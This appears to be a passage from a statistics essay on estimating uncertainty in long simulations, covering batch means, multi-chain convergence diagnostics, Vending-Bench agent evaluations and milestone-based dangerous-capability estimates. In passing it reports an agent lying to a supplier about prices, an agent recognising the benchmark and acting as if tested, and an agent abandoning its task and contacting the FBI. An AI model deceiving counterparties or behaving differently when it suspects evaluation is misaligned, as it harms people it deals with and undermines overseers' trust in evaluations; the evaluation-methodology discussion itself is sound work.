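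In *Variance Estimation Using Replicated Batch Means*, Andradóttir and Argon (2001) proposed a compromise between one long run and many short ones. The researcher makes a few independent runs, cuts each into batches and computes the standard error from all the batch averages together. Restarting only a few times keeps the starting bias small, and using separate runs gives some chance of seeing different behaviour.

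Their numerical test computed 90% intervals from series of 128 steps, divided into 32 batches of four. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring steps, the intervals contained the true mean 82% of the time for one run, 83% for four runs of eight batches each, and 61% for 32 runs of four steps, averaged over 21 starting distributions. With a correlation of 0.9, these figures fell to 49%, 48% and 21%, because batches of four steps are far too short when the correlation is that strong. The 32 separate runs also depended heavily on the starting state. At that correlation, their intervals contained the true mean 88% of the time for the best starting distribution and never for the worst.

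These averages show only a small benefit from mixing the designs, but this series had no separate modes. *Replicated batch means for steady-state simulations* (2006) also tested a small, nearly decomposable process. With good choices of starting state and number of runs, the mixed design's intervals were about as reliable as those of ordinary batch means, and sometimes noticeably more reliable.

Pooling the batches is safe only if the runs have similar averages. Suppose four runs of the two-mode counter, each cut into ten batches, have average waits of 2, 2, 10 and 10 minutes. Treating the 40 batch averages as independent gives a standard error of about 0.6 minutes. Using the four run averages instead gives 2.3 minutes. All ten batches of a run share its mode, so the data contain four observations of the mode rather than 40. The overall average of 6 minutes is correct only because two runs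 happened to start in each mode.

### One chain or several

Statisticians had the same argument in 1992 about Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method for studying a probability distribution that is too complicated to sample from directly. The researcher simulates a random walk, called a chain, whose long-run distribution is the one being studied, and averages over its steps. As in a queue, the steps are correlated and the early ones depend on the starting point.

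Gelman and Rubin (1992), in *A Single Series from the Gibbs Sampler Provides a False Sense of Security*, argued that you can't tell from a single chain whether it has run long enough. Their example was a model of a magnet with 10,000 sites on a grid, each pointing up or down, with neighbours tending to align. They ran two chains of 2,000 steps, one starting from a random arrangement and the other with all sites aligned, and tracked the correlation between neighbouring sites. Each chain appeared to have settled when plotted alone, but the two had settled at different values. Over its first 500 steps, the random-start chain had also appeared to settle after about 300, but the next 1,500 steps showed that it hadn't.

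They proposed comparing the variation between chains with the variation within them. The researcher starts several chains from points more widely spread than the target distribution, runs each for $2n$ steps and discards the first half. Let $W$ be the average variance within a chain and $V$ the variance of the chains' averages. If every chain has explored the whole distribution, $V$ is small relative to $W$. If the chains are stuck in different regions, $V$ is large. Leaving out small corrections, the statistic is

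$$\hat{R} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{n-1}{n}W + V}{W}}$$

$\hat{R}$ approaches 1 as the chains lengthen. In *Inference from Iterative Simulation Using Multiple Sequences* (1992), Gelman and Rubin interpret it as an estimate of how much sharper the result might become if the simulation continued indefinitely. For the two-mode counter, with run averages of 2, 2, 10 and 10 and a variance of 4 within each run, $V$ is 21.3 and $\hat{R}$ is 2.5. Four runs of the autoregressive series, with 2,500 retained steps each, would typically give an $\hat{R}$ of about 1.004.

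Geyer replied that chains that are too short can't support a valid conclusion, and that one chain is sufficient if it is long enough. He accepted that disagreement between chains proves they are too short, but he did not count agreement as evidence that they are long enough. His example was the "witch's hat", a distribution with a wide flat brim and a narrow peak. A chain that updates one coordinate at a time can reach the peak only when all its other coordinates are already within the peak's range. If the peak covers a tenth of each axis in ten dimensions, the chance is about one in a billion per update. Many short chains with scattered starts would all miss the peak and give the same wrong answer. He also objected that choosing suitably spread starting points requires knowledge of the distribution that the researcher may not have.

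A mistake then weakened Geyer's case. He had rerun one of Gelman and Rubin's examples for a million steps and seen no sign of trouble. In a note added just before publication, he reported that he had entered one of the model's assumptions incorrectly, so the chain had no long-run distribution. It had spent the whole run in a region that looked like the right answer. A chain started at a low enough value revealed the fault, but Geyer pointed out that someone who didn't already suspect a problem there might not have tried such a value.

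I think the case for several long chains is stronger, mainly because splitting one run into several adds little error. In the autoregressive example, the total error of four runs of 2,500 steps is only about 1% larger than that of one run of 10,000. By comparing the runs, the researcher can detect some failures that wouldn't show up in a single run. Geyer is right that this comparison can't detect a region that every chain has missed.

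A low $\hat{R}$ doesn't show that the estimate is precise, either. According to Stata's *bayesstats grubin* manual page, the literature suggests values below 1.2, and researchers often use a stricter limit of 1.1. When the chains all follow the same long-run distribution, $\hat{R}^2$ is roughly $1/(1 - 1/e)$, where $e$ is the effective sample size of one chain. An $\hat{R}$ of 1.1 corresponds to about six independent observations per chain. With four chains at that limit, the estimated mean would have a standard error of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

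The researcher still has to calculate the standard error separately, for example from batches within each chain once the chains agree. Flegal, Haran and Jones found 39 papers that used Markov chain Monte Carlo in the journals they searched, but only three directly addressed the simulation error in their estimates.

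## A simulated business run for months

In a queue simulation, one long run can be split into batches that stand in for separate runs, because the effect of any one customer soon fades. When an AI agent runs a simulated business, a mistake in the first week can affect every later week, so the weeks may not be independent observations. Evaluators may be tempted to treat them as independent anyway, because a single simulated year can cost hundreds of dollars.

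### Five runs of a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers through a search engine, orders by email, and directs a second agent that stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. A language model writes the suppliers' replies. Daily sales depend on price, product variety, season, weather, day of the week and random noise.

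A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Each model was run five times, and most runs took 5 to 10 hours.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average of $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476, less than the $500 it started with. Only three of its five runs made money. The other two must have ended between $476 and $500, so the three successful runs averaged about $3,370. Even if those three had scored the same, the standard deviation across runs would be about $1,580 and the standard error of the average about $700. With five scores, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, from about $250 to $4,200. This interval assumes a bell curve, which is a poor fit for two separate clusters of scores. One person who tried the task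 for five hours made $844, well within the interval.

Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within days without selling anything, and one succeeded. The average of $572 implies that the successful run ended between $859 and $955. An evaluator who had done only one of these runs would probably have missed the success.

### How a run breaks down

The failures usually began when an agent read the expected delivery date in a supplier's confirmation email and assumed, on the morning of that date, that the goods had arrived. Sometimes the goods came later in the day, so the agent's attempt to restock the machine produced an error. Waiting a day would have solved the problem, but the agent looked for other explanations.

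In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent sent urgent emails to executives and then announced, at message 245 of 1,076, that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee kept appearing, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. It never went back to work. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began typing its tool commands as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.

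Agents rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did in one run. It declared its business a failure at message 245 and gave up. More than 800 messages later, it noticed from the date of an email that its goods had arrived after it had tried to restock. It then stocked the machine and made some sales.

An agent that sells nothing loses $2 a day. If an evaluator splits such a run into weeks and treats each week as a trial, every trial shows a loss of $14, and the estimated standard error is zero. For Sonnet, such a run would give an estimated loss with no apparent uncertainty, even though the model more than quadrupled its money on average.

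Even runs that began well tended to decline. Sonnet stopped selling after 102 days on average, and all the models used their tools much less after about day 120. One possible cause is limited memory, since the agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, although it could also save notes. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's sales stopped with the day its memory filled up. The correlation across nine models was only 0.167, and they concluded that growing input could not fully explain the decline.

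That correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro and rises to 0.81 without it. The model's published average and minimum are identical, which suggests that its figures come from a single run. Even the higher correlation wouldn't show that full memory causes the decline, because an agent that uses many messages per day both fills its memory and reaches the 2,000-message limit in fewer days. Sonnet's sales continued for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, which is better evidence for the paper's conclusion but doesn't show whether losing older information played a part.

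### A full year and its cost

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a full simulated year and scores the agent on its bank balance at the end. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. The company, where Backlund and Petersson work, averages five runs per model. Its leaderboard in late September 2026 included these results:

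| Model | Average balance | ± |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | $373 |

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, far more than any of these.

A ± next to an average may be a standard deviation or a standard error, and the two differ here by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is 4.1 standard errors if the ± values are standard deviations, but only 1.8 if they are standard errors, in which case the lead could be due to chance. The two Opus models are indistinguishable either way.

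Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place by mid-November with $16,484, about $970 ahead of Astra, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Carbon varies as much as Astra, the power formula used for SWE-bench gives 20 runs of each model to detect a difference of that size if Astra's ± is a standard deviation, and 97 if it is a standard error. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the API fees for one Astra run at $810, so the Astra runs alone would cost about $16,000 for 20 or $79,000 for 97.

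Budgets like these keep the number of runs small. *MerchantBench*, which simulates an online shop over 365 days, tested eight models in two agent frameworks with 48 runs in total, or three per combination if divided equally. But each run contains 52 weeks, so an evaluator who could count every week as an observation would have 156 per combination.

### What the weeks of one run leave out

Suppose an evaluator scores an agent on each of $S$ segments of a run, such as weeks. Let $\mu$ be the agent's average segment score over all the runs it might make. The score of segment $s$ in run $r$ is

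$$x_{rs} = \mu + b_r + e_{rs}$$

where $b_r$ is the run effect, a departure from the average that every segment of the run shares, and $e_{rs}$ is noise that differs from segment to segment. The run effect has variance $\tau^2$ and the noise has variance $\omega^2$. All of these terms are independent of each other.

Averaging over the segments of one run reduces the noise but leaves the run effect as it was:

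$$\bar{x}_r = \mu + b_r + \bar{e}_r \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}_r) = \tau^2 + \frac{\omega^2}{S}$$

To estimate this variance from the run itself, the evaluator would measure how far each segment lies from the run's average. But both contain $b_r$, so it cancels:

$$x_{rs} - \bar{x}_r = e_{rs} - \bar{e}_r$$

The variance among segments therefore estimates $\omega^2$ alone. Dividing by $S$, as in batch means, gives $\omega^2/S$, which omits $\tau^2$. No formula can recover $\tau^2$ from these scores, because a run with $\mu = 60$ and no run effect produces exactly the same scores as one with $\mu = 50$ and a run effect of 10.

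With $\tau = 10$, $\omega = 20$ and $S = 50$, the evaluator would report a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{400}{50}} = 2.8 \quad\text{when the true one is}\quad \sqrt{100 + \frac{400}{50}} = 10.4$$

The nominal 95% interval extends 5.5 points either side of the average, only about half of one true standard error, so it contains $\mu$ about 41% of the time. In a run four times as long, the claimed standard error falls to 1.4 but the true one falls only to 10.1, so the interval contains $\mu$ 22% of the time.

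This is the earlier formula for correlated observations in another form. Two segments of the same run have a correlation of $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\omega^2)$, here 0.2, so even an endless run gives no more information than five segments, each from a separate run. The usual check for correlation between neighbouring batches won't detect the problem, because it measures departures from the run's own average.

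With $R$ runs of $S$ segments each, the variance becomes

$$\frac{\tau^2}{R} + \frac{\omega^2}{RS}$$

The table shows what happens when the evaluator divides the same 50 segments among more runs, assuming for now that short and long runs have the same average.

| Runs | Segments per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 25 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 3.2 |

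Five runs of ten segments have half the error of the single long run for the same total simulated time. They also make the run effect visible if the evaluator calculates the standard error from the five run averages, as with the two-mode counter. Treating all 50 segments as independent would typically give a standard error of 3.1 instead of 5.3, and the confidence interval would contain $\mu$ only about 75% of the time. The standard error estimated from five averages is still rough, with a relative error of about 35%.

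In a simulated business, a run effect can come from a single email. Andon Labs reports that on day 6 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier it was paying $1.00 per soda when it was really paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. If that price lasted all year and the agent sold ten sodas a day, the lie would add about $1,260 to the final balance. Because every later week would benefit, the spread among those weeks wouldn't show the effect.

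A growing business also lacks a stable long-run distribution, which is the first condition for batch means. The agent buys its stock with earlier profits, so a bad first month leaves it with less to sell in the second. The quantity to estimate in Vending-Bench 2 is the balance at the end of one year, and each run provides one observation of it.

### When the score itself is wrong

The run effect makes the standard error too small. Segments and short runs can also bias the score itself, and a simple model of breakdowns shows both problems. Suppose a healthy agent earns $200 a week, but each week it has a 2% chance of breaking down, after which it never recovers and only pays the $14 in fees. It stays healthy for $L$ of the year's 52 weeks, on average

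$$E[L] = \sum_{t=1}^{52} 0.98^t = 31.9$$

and its average gain is $214 \times 31.9 - 14 \times 52$, or about $6,090. About 35% of runs never break down and gain $10,400. An evaluator who happens to see one of these, and cuts it into weeks, will be confident of a figure that is 71% too high.

Five full-year runs give a rough answer to this. The standard deviation between runs in this model is about $4,040, so the mean of five runs has a standard error of about $1,800.

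Suppose the evaluator saves money by stopping each run after ten weeks. The average gain is $1,778, which scales up to $9,250 for a year. That estimate is 52% too high, because most of the breakdowns would have happened after week ten. A thousand ten-week runs would reduce the standard error but leave the same bias. The only direct remedy is to let some runs last the full year. Unlike in the queue example, where the early stretch had to be discarded, the score here covers the whole year, so the bias comes from leaving out the later weeks.

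A single run that stays healthy also gives no evidence of what an agent does after a breakdown or whether it recovers. Stopping runs at the first sign of trouble would save money, but it would have ended the Gemini 2.0 Flash run before it recovered. If breakdowns are rare, gathering this evidence from more full runs is slow, and an evaluator may prefer to start agents in a prepared broken state.

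Repeating full runs from the same starting state doesn't show how much the results depend on that state. Backlund and Petersson varied the starting state for GPT-4o mini. With $100 instead of $500, the agent sold far fewer units, and with a daily fee of $5 instead of $2, every run ended before day 100. Five runs from $500 can estimate performance from that balance, but a claim about small businesses in general requires enough different starting balances, fees and locations to estimate how much the starting state matters, just as a claim about coding in general requires many tasks.

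A simulation can bias every run in the same way. 新智元 reports Andon Labs' finding that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and recalled details of the original paper. The agent suspected that supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints were tests. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution. If Fable has the same suspicion in every run, more runs can't show what it would earn in a business it believed was real, and the evaluator would have to change the scenario until the agent no longer recognised it. If the suspicion arises in only some runs, it is a run effect that more runs will average out.

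### Resetting everything between segments

The best defence of segments is that an evaluator can reset the agent and its environment after each one. A full reset removes whatever the segments share, so each gets its own run effect. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{\tau^2 + \omega^2}{S} = \frac{100 + 400}{50} = 10$$

which gives a standard error of 3.2, the same as for 50 separate runs. The spread among the segments now includes both kinds of variation, so it also gives the right estimate. This argument is correct, because after a full reset the segments are simply runs.

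*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses resets in this way for 106 office tasks in 23 web applications, such as project-management and finance software. The applications are restored to a fixed initial state before each attempt, so one agent's changes to a database can't affect the next attempt. Most of the tasks take more than 100 steps, but each is designed to start from that state, so the reset doesn't change the target quantity.

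In a vending business, a reset has to cover the cash, the stock, orders in transit, the inbox and anything the agent has written down. The agent in the original benchmark could save notes in three places outside its 30,000-token context window. If the evaluator cleared the window but left a note in which the agent had wrongly recorded that the business had closed, the agent might start the next segment with the same false belief.

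A partial reset can leave most of the error in place. Suppose that 40 of the 100 units of run-effect variance come from the agent's memory and 60 from the state of the business. If the evaluator clears only the memory, the variance of the average is

$$60 + \frac{40 + 400}{50} = 68.8$$

The true standard error is 8.3, compared with 10.4 without any reset, while the segments suggest 3.0.

A full reset also changes what the evaluator measures. If the agent starts again from $500 every Monday, 52 weeks of simulation give 52 independent observations of a first week. Since suppliers take a few days to deliver, the agent spends much of that week finding one and waiting for the goods. Those observations don't show how the agent performs in the eleventh month, or whether it copes when a trusted supplier closes. MerchantBench delays the outcomes of orders so that agents have to revisit earlier decisions,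 and short segments would cut many of those outcomes off. Starting each trial from a saved copy of the business from month ten would bring back the later conditions, but all the trials would share the first ten months of one run.

Resets therefore solve the problem for tasks that are already short, but in a simulation of a year-long business, they change what the evaluation measures.

### What segments can measure

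Segments are useful for studying change within a run, because the run effect cancels out of a comparison between early and late weeks. With $\omega = 20$ and 25 segments in each half of a run, the difference between the halves has a standard error of

$$20\sqrt{\frac{2}{25}} = 5.7$$

however large $\tau$ is. A single run can thus show that this agent declined on this occasion. Whether the agent usually declines is a question about runs again, and the evaluator should calculate one early-to-late difference per run and use the spread among those differences.

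In 2025, tool use fell in all the models as the simulation went on. On Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year. Declining tool use is therefore less of a concern as a source of bias for these models, but their final balances still vary by thousands of dollars between runs if the ± values are standard errors.

Longer runs also reduce the noise in each run's average, up to a point. In the example with $\tau = 10$ and $\omega = 20$, the variance of that average is 500 for a run of one segment, 140 for ten and 108 for 50. The first ten segments remove most of the noise, and the next 40 remove little more if the score is a weekly average that doesn't drift.

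Short runs with full resets are also an efficient way to estimate how often something happens. In the breakdown model, 50 ten-week runs contain about 457 weeks in which a healthy agent could break down. Full-year runs totaling the same 500 weeks contain only about 313, because the agent has already broken down in the rest. The short runs would typically produce nine breakdowns and an estimated risk of 2% a week, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The evaluator can use that rate to calculate the expected gain for a year without the 52% bias of scaling up the ten-week profits. The calculation assumes that the risk is the same in week 40 as in week 4, which only runs that reach week 40 can test.

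## Tasks split at milestones

Weeks cut from one simulated year all share that year's history. An evaluator can also split a task at milestones, which are intermediate states of the task, and start a fresh agent at each one. Each agent starts in an environment prepared with the files and records it would have if it had completed the earlier steps itself.

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind used milestones in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) because complete successes on long tasks are rare. If an agent completes a task once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs 1,000 attempts on average to see one success, and each attempt may take hours. For a dangerous capability, even that rate may be too high to accept. The milestone method has four steps:

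1. List the milestones in the order in which the agent has to pass them.
2. For each milestone, prepare the environment as if the agent had passed all the earlier ones.
3. Run the agent several times from each prepared state and record how often it passes the next milestone.
4. Multiply the success rates.

With $k$ milestones, the estimated probability of completing the task is

$$P = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_k$$

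where $q_i$ is the probability that a run passes milestone $i$ once it has passed all the earlier ones. This is exact if every successful run passes the same milestones in the same order. But runs from prepared states may not estimate the right $q_i$.

### More precision from the same number of runs

Suppose a task has three milestones with success rates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so the agent completes it 1% of the time. The relative standard error is the standard error divided by the rate itself. For 60 complete attempts it is

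$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.01}{60 \times 0.01}} = 1.28$$

The error is larger than the rate, and there is a 55% chance that all 60 attempts fail.

Now suppose the evaluator makes 20 runs from each of the three starting points instead. With $m_i$ runs at milestone $i$, the relative variances of the three estimates approximately add up:

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{1-q_i}{m_i q_i}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + 4 + 9}{20}} = 0.84$$

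The approximation is slightly optimistic for so few runs, and an exact calculation gives 0.91. Matching that would take about 120 complete attempts. Splitting the task also lowers the chance of an estimate of zero, from 55% to 13%. The runs are shorter too. Sixty complete attempts, each stopped at its first failure, contain 96 milestone attempts on average, compared with 60 here.

The approximate error is smallest when the number of runs $m_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{(1-q_i)/q_i}$, rather than equal across milestones. Here that means 10, 20 and 30 runs, which give a relative standard error of 0.77. The evaluator needs a rough idea of the rates to choose these numbers, but the hardest milestone should usually get the most runs.

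The benefit of splitting a task grows as success becomes rarer. If a task has six milestones, each with a success rate of 0.1, the agent completes the whole task once in a million attempts on average. Estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 0.5 would take about four million complete attempts, compared with about 1,430 runs divided equally among the milestones.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) proved that running each milestone $N$ times never gives a larger variance than making $N$ complete attempts. Their proof uses the approximate formula, but the result also holds for the exact one. It assumes that the product of the milestone rates equals the true success rate, an assumption they tested separately.

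### Ten tasks graded in two ways

Højmark and colleagues chose ten tasks whose steps depend heavily on each other, such as a calculation in which each result feeds into the next. Agents based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs per milestone. In both kinds of run, the agent had to submit its intermediate results so the researchers could see which milestones it passed.

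The complete runs were graded in two ways. Strict grading required the correct value at every milestone, in order, and a correct final answer. Outcome grading required only the correct final answer. The upper limit in the table is the 97.5th percentile of the milestone estimate.

| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Complete runs, strict | Complete runs, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
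| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
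| Food sales | 2 | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Double then double | 8 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

Under strict grading, only the agent script task had a success rate outside the interval of its milestone estimate. Its "true" rate of 1% came from a single success in 100 runs. An agent with a rate of 0.3%, the interval's upper limit, would succeed at least once in 100 runs 26% of the time, so this miss is weak evidence against the method.

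Under outcome grading, the milestone estimate was below the complete-run rate for all ten tasks, and for seven of them the complete-run rate was above the estimate's upper limit. The complete-run rates also have sampling error, and the gaps for marathon pace and the Collatz sequence could be due to chance. The gaps for freon volume and the scavenger hunt are far too large to be explained that way.

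Both gradings use the same runs, so comparing them shows which successes the milestone method missed. On the freon task, 33 of the 100 runs reached the correct answer without meeting every milestone requirement. Over all ten tasks, 121 of the 582 successful runs did so, or about a fifth. The milestone method counts only one route to the goal, but a run may complete steps in a different order, as in a crossword, or find a solution that the evaluator didn't foresee. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to get worse on complex tasks. In a large codebase with several bugs, for example, an agent can often start with any of them.

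Outcome grading is usually the relevant kind for safety evaluators, because they care whether the agent reaches the outcome. Under outcome grading, the method makes the agent look less capable than it is, which is the more dangerous error in a safety evaluation.

If the agent never passes a milestone, the product is zero. For this case, Phuong and colleagues used a method called expert best-of-N. The model proposes several possible next messages, ranked by probability, and a human expert picks the first one that would make progress. If the expert picks number $i$, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by $1/(i(i+1))$. Even if the expert always picks the first message, every step halves the estimate, so eight trivial steps reduce it to 1/256, or 0.4%. Højmark and colleagues obtained the same estimate on the doubling task, which the agent solved 96% of the time. They found that these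 estimates correlated little with actual success rates.

### Good plans and bad plans

The product can be wrong even when every successful run passes every milestone in order. Suppose half of all runs follow a good plan, with a 0.9 chance of passing each of three milestones, and half follow a bad plan, with a 0.1 chance at each. The true success rate is

$$\frac{0.9^3 + 0.1^3}{2} = 0.365$$

If an evaluator starts fresh agents at each prepared milestone, they again choose the good plan half the time, so the average success rate at each milestone is 0.5. The product of the three rates is $0.5^3$, or 0.125, about a third of the true success rate.

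In a complete run, the plan is a run effect, like the early email that changed a whole simulated year. Of the runs that pass the first milestone, 90% have the good plan, so the second success rate should be 0.82 rather than 0.5. Of those that pass the second, nearly 99% have it, so the third rate should be 0.89. The probability of passing all three is then 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 0.365. Starting fresh agents at every milestone removes this selection for runs with the good plan.

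More runs per milestone don't remove the bias. With 20 runs at each milestone, the estimate is 0.125 with a standard error of 0.05. With 1,000 runs, the standard error falls to 0.007, so the evaluator is more confident in an estimate that is still wrong.

The product of the average rates can also overestimate the success rate. For two milestones, the true success rate equals that product plus the covariance of the two rates across plans. If one plan has rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other has 0.1 and 0.9, both complete the task 9% of the time, but the product of the averages is 25%. An agent that rushes through the early steps and is then more likely to fail the later ones would produce this pattern.

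A better approach is to continue from states that the agent itself reached. Researchers who estimate the probability of rare network failures do this with fixed-level splitting, which *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes. Whenever a simulated run reaches the next level, the program stores everything needed to restart it, and the next stage begins from the stored states. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) adds that the simulator must be able to resume from such a state with fresh randomness. For an agent, the stored state must include its conversation and notes as well as the files, because the plan may exist only in the conversation. In the two-plan example, this method would recover the correct 0.365.

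Højmark and colleagues similarly started each later milestone from the saved text of a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous one. This helps explain why their estimates fitted well under strict grading. Phuong and colleagues instead used states from a human-written solution.

Stored states work less well when success is rare. If only one of 20 runs passes the first milestone, every later run starts from that one state, and adding more later runs can't show how much states that pass the milestone differ. If no run passes, there is nothing to store, and the evaluator has to prepare a state by hand.

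Højmark and colleagues suggested adapting other methods for sampling rare events, and researchers have begun to try this on language models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts lead to a severe response. It varies the prompts that reached one level of severity to find prompts that reach the next, then multiplies the conditional probabilities of reaching each level. The result is a probability over prompts, so the method would need changes to estimate how often an agent completes a long task.

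### Starting from someone else's correct work

A hand-prepared state may be better than anything the agent would have produced, which makes the next milestone too easy. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) arranged 304 bugs from open-source projects into 100 chains, mostly of three related bugs each. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the project's developers had written the earlier fixes in the chain, and 36.5% when the agents had to build on their own earlier work. Both figures are averages over seven models and three ways of managing the agent's context. In many of the failures, an earlier fix had left out supporting changes that a later one needed.

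The milestone method uses success rates among runs that passed every earlier milestone, but these agents continued to the next bug even after failing the previous one, so this large gap doesn't measure the method's error. Comparing results for whole chains is fairer. When separate runs each started from correct code, agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains, which estimates the product of the success rates, averaged over chains. When agents worked through the chains themselves, they fixed every bug in 17.0%, so the product was too high by a factor of about 1.2. The whole-chain rate fell in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and context management, and rose in two.

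*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen et al., 2026) found a similar gap for 98 milestones in the development of seven software projects. Agents scored above 80% when each milestone started from a correct version of the code, but at most 38% when they developed the code continuously. These scores include milestones that follow earlier failures and give credit for partial progress, so multiplying them would not give a completion probability.

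*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu et al., 2026) points out further ways in which a prepared start can differ from a real one. Describing the next milestone tells the agent how to divide up the task, which it would otherwise have to work out. Runs of separate stages may together get more time or more retries than one complete run. An agent's valid solution to one stage may also be incompatible with the prepared state for the next, so the product may combine stages that could never occur in the same run.

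### Forty failures and no successes

Agents often fail every run at every milestone. On one four-milestone task, Phuong and colleagues ran Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra ten times from each prepared state, and neither model passed any milestone. They reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the probability that a complete run succeeds.

However, a deployed agent may try many times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a record implies about a campaign of attempts, each of which is one try at one milestone. The implication depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

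The first step is to find which success rates are still compatible with the record, as for safety suites that record no failures. If the agent has the same success rate $p$ at all four milestones, it fails all 40 runs with probability $(1-p)^{40}$. Setting this to 2.5%, for 97.5% confidence, gives

$$p = 1 - 0.025^{1/40} = 0.088$$

Unequal rates are also compatible with the record, but their product is never larger than $0.088^4$, or about 0.00006.

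If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it has to pass all four milestones in a row. In a campaign of $B$ attempts, such a streak can end on any of the last $B-3$, so the probability of completing the task is at most $(B-3) \times 0.00006$. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185.

If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total. At a success rate of 0.088, the probability of at least four successes is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the same 40 failures support the 1% limit for only 10 attempts. Over 100 attempts, the 40 failures are compatible with a completion probability of 98% if progress is kept, compared with less than 0.6% if every failure resets the task.

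Whether a failure resets the task also determines how many runs to plan. To support the 1% limit for a campaign of 1,000 attempts, the paper's general formula requires 16 failures and no successes at each of the four milestones if failures reset the task, and about 1,300 failures and no successes if progress is kept.

All of these figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the success rate from each prepared state is an upper limit on the agent's success rate at that milestone in deployment, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. The test can't check this, because it contains no runs in which the agent reached a milestone on its own. The assumption could fail if the agent learns from its failed attempts or reaches a more favourable state than the prepared one. The model also excludes other routes to the goal, which accounted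 for about a fifth of the successes in the ten-task experiment.

A hidden cause shared by all the attempts in a campaign is enough to invalidate the result. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two milestones in which every attempt in a campaign succeeds with probability $r$, and otherwise every attempt fails. Runs from each prepared state succeed at rate $r$, so the product of the two rates is $r^2$, but the agent completes the task with probability $r$. In the four-milestone record, a shared cause of this type with $r = 0.088$ would still produce 40 failures in 40 fresh runs 2.5% of the time. The record would then be compatible with an 8.8% chance of completing the task in just four attempts, even if every failure resets the task.

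### Checking the product on easier tasks

Evaluators can test the milestone method on easier tasks of the same kind, where the agent succeeds often enough for complete runs to give a good estimate too. Peng and colleagues recommend fixing the milestones, prepared states and budgets in advance, and calculating the product of the milestone rates before the complete runs. The evaluator should multiply the rates within each task before averaging over tasks. Otherwise, mixing easy and hard tasks distorts the product in the same way as mixing good and bad plans.

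The natural comparison is the ratio of the product to the success rate $P$ in $n$ complete runs. If the two estimates are independent, the variance of the logarithm of that ratio is approximately

$$\sum_i \frac{1-q_i}{m_i q_i} + \frac{1-P}{nP}$$

If an agent passes each of a task's three milestones 80% of the time, it should complete the task 51% of the time. With 50 runs per milestone and 50 complete runs, the formula gives a standard error of 0.18 for the log ratio. The 95% interval for the ratio extends a factor of 1.44 in each direction, which is narrow enough to detect the threefold error in the two-plan example but not an error of 20%. Ten such tasks would narrow the factor to 1.12 if they all had the same true ratio. If the ratio differs between tasks, the evaluator should calculate the standard error from the spread of the ten log ratios.

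Grading the complete runs both ways helps find the cause of a discrepancy. If many runs succeed without passing every milestone, the list of milestones is too narrow. If the strict success rate also differs from the product, the prepared states are a likely cause.

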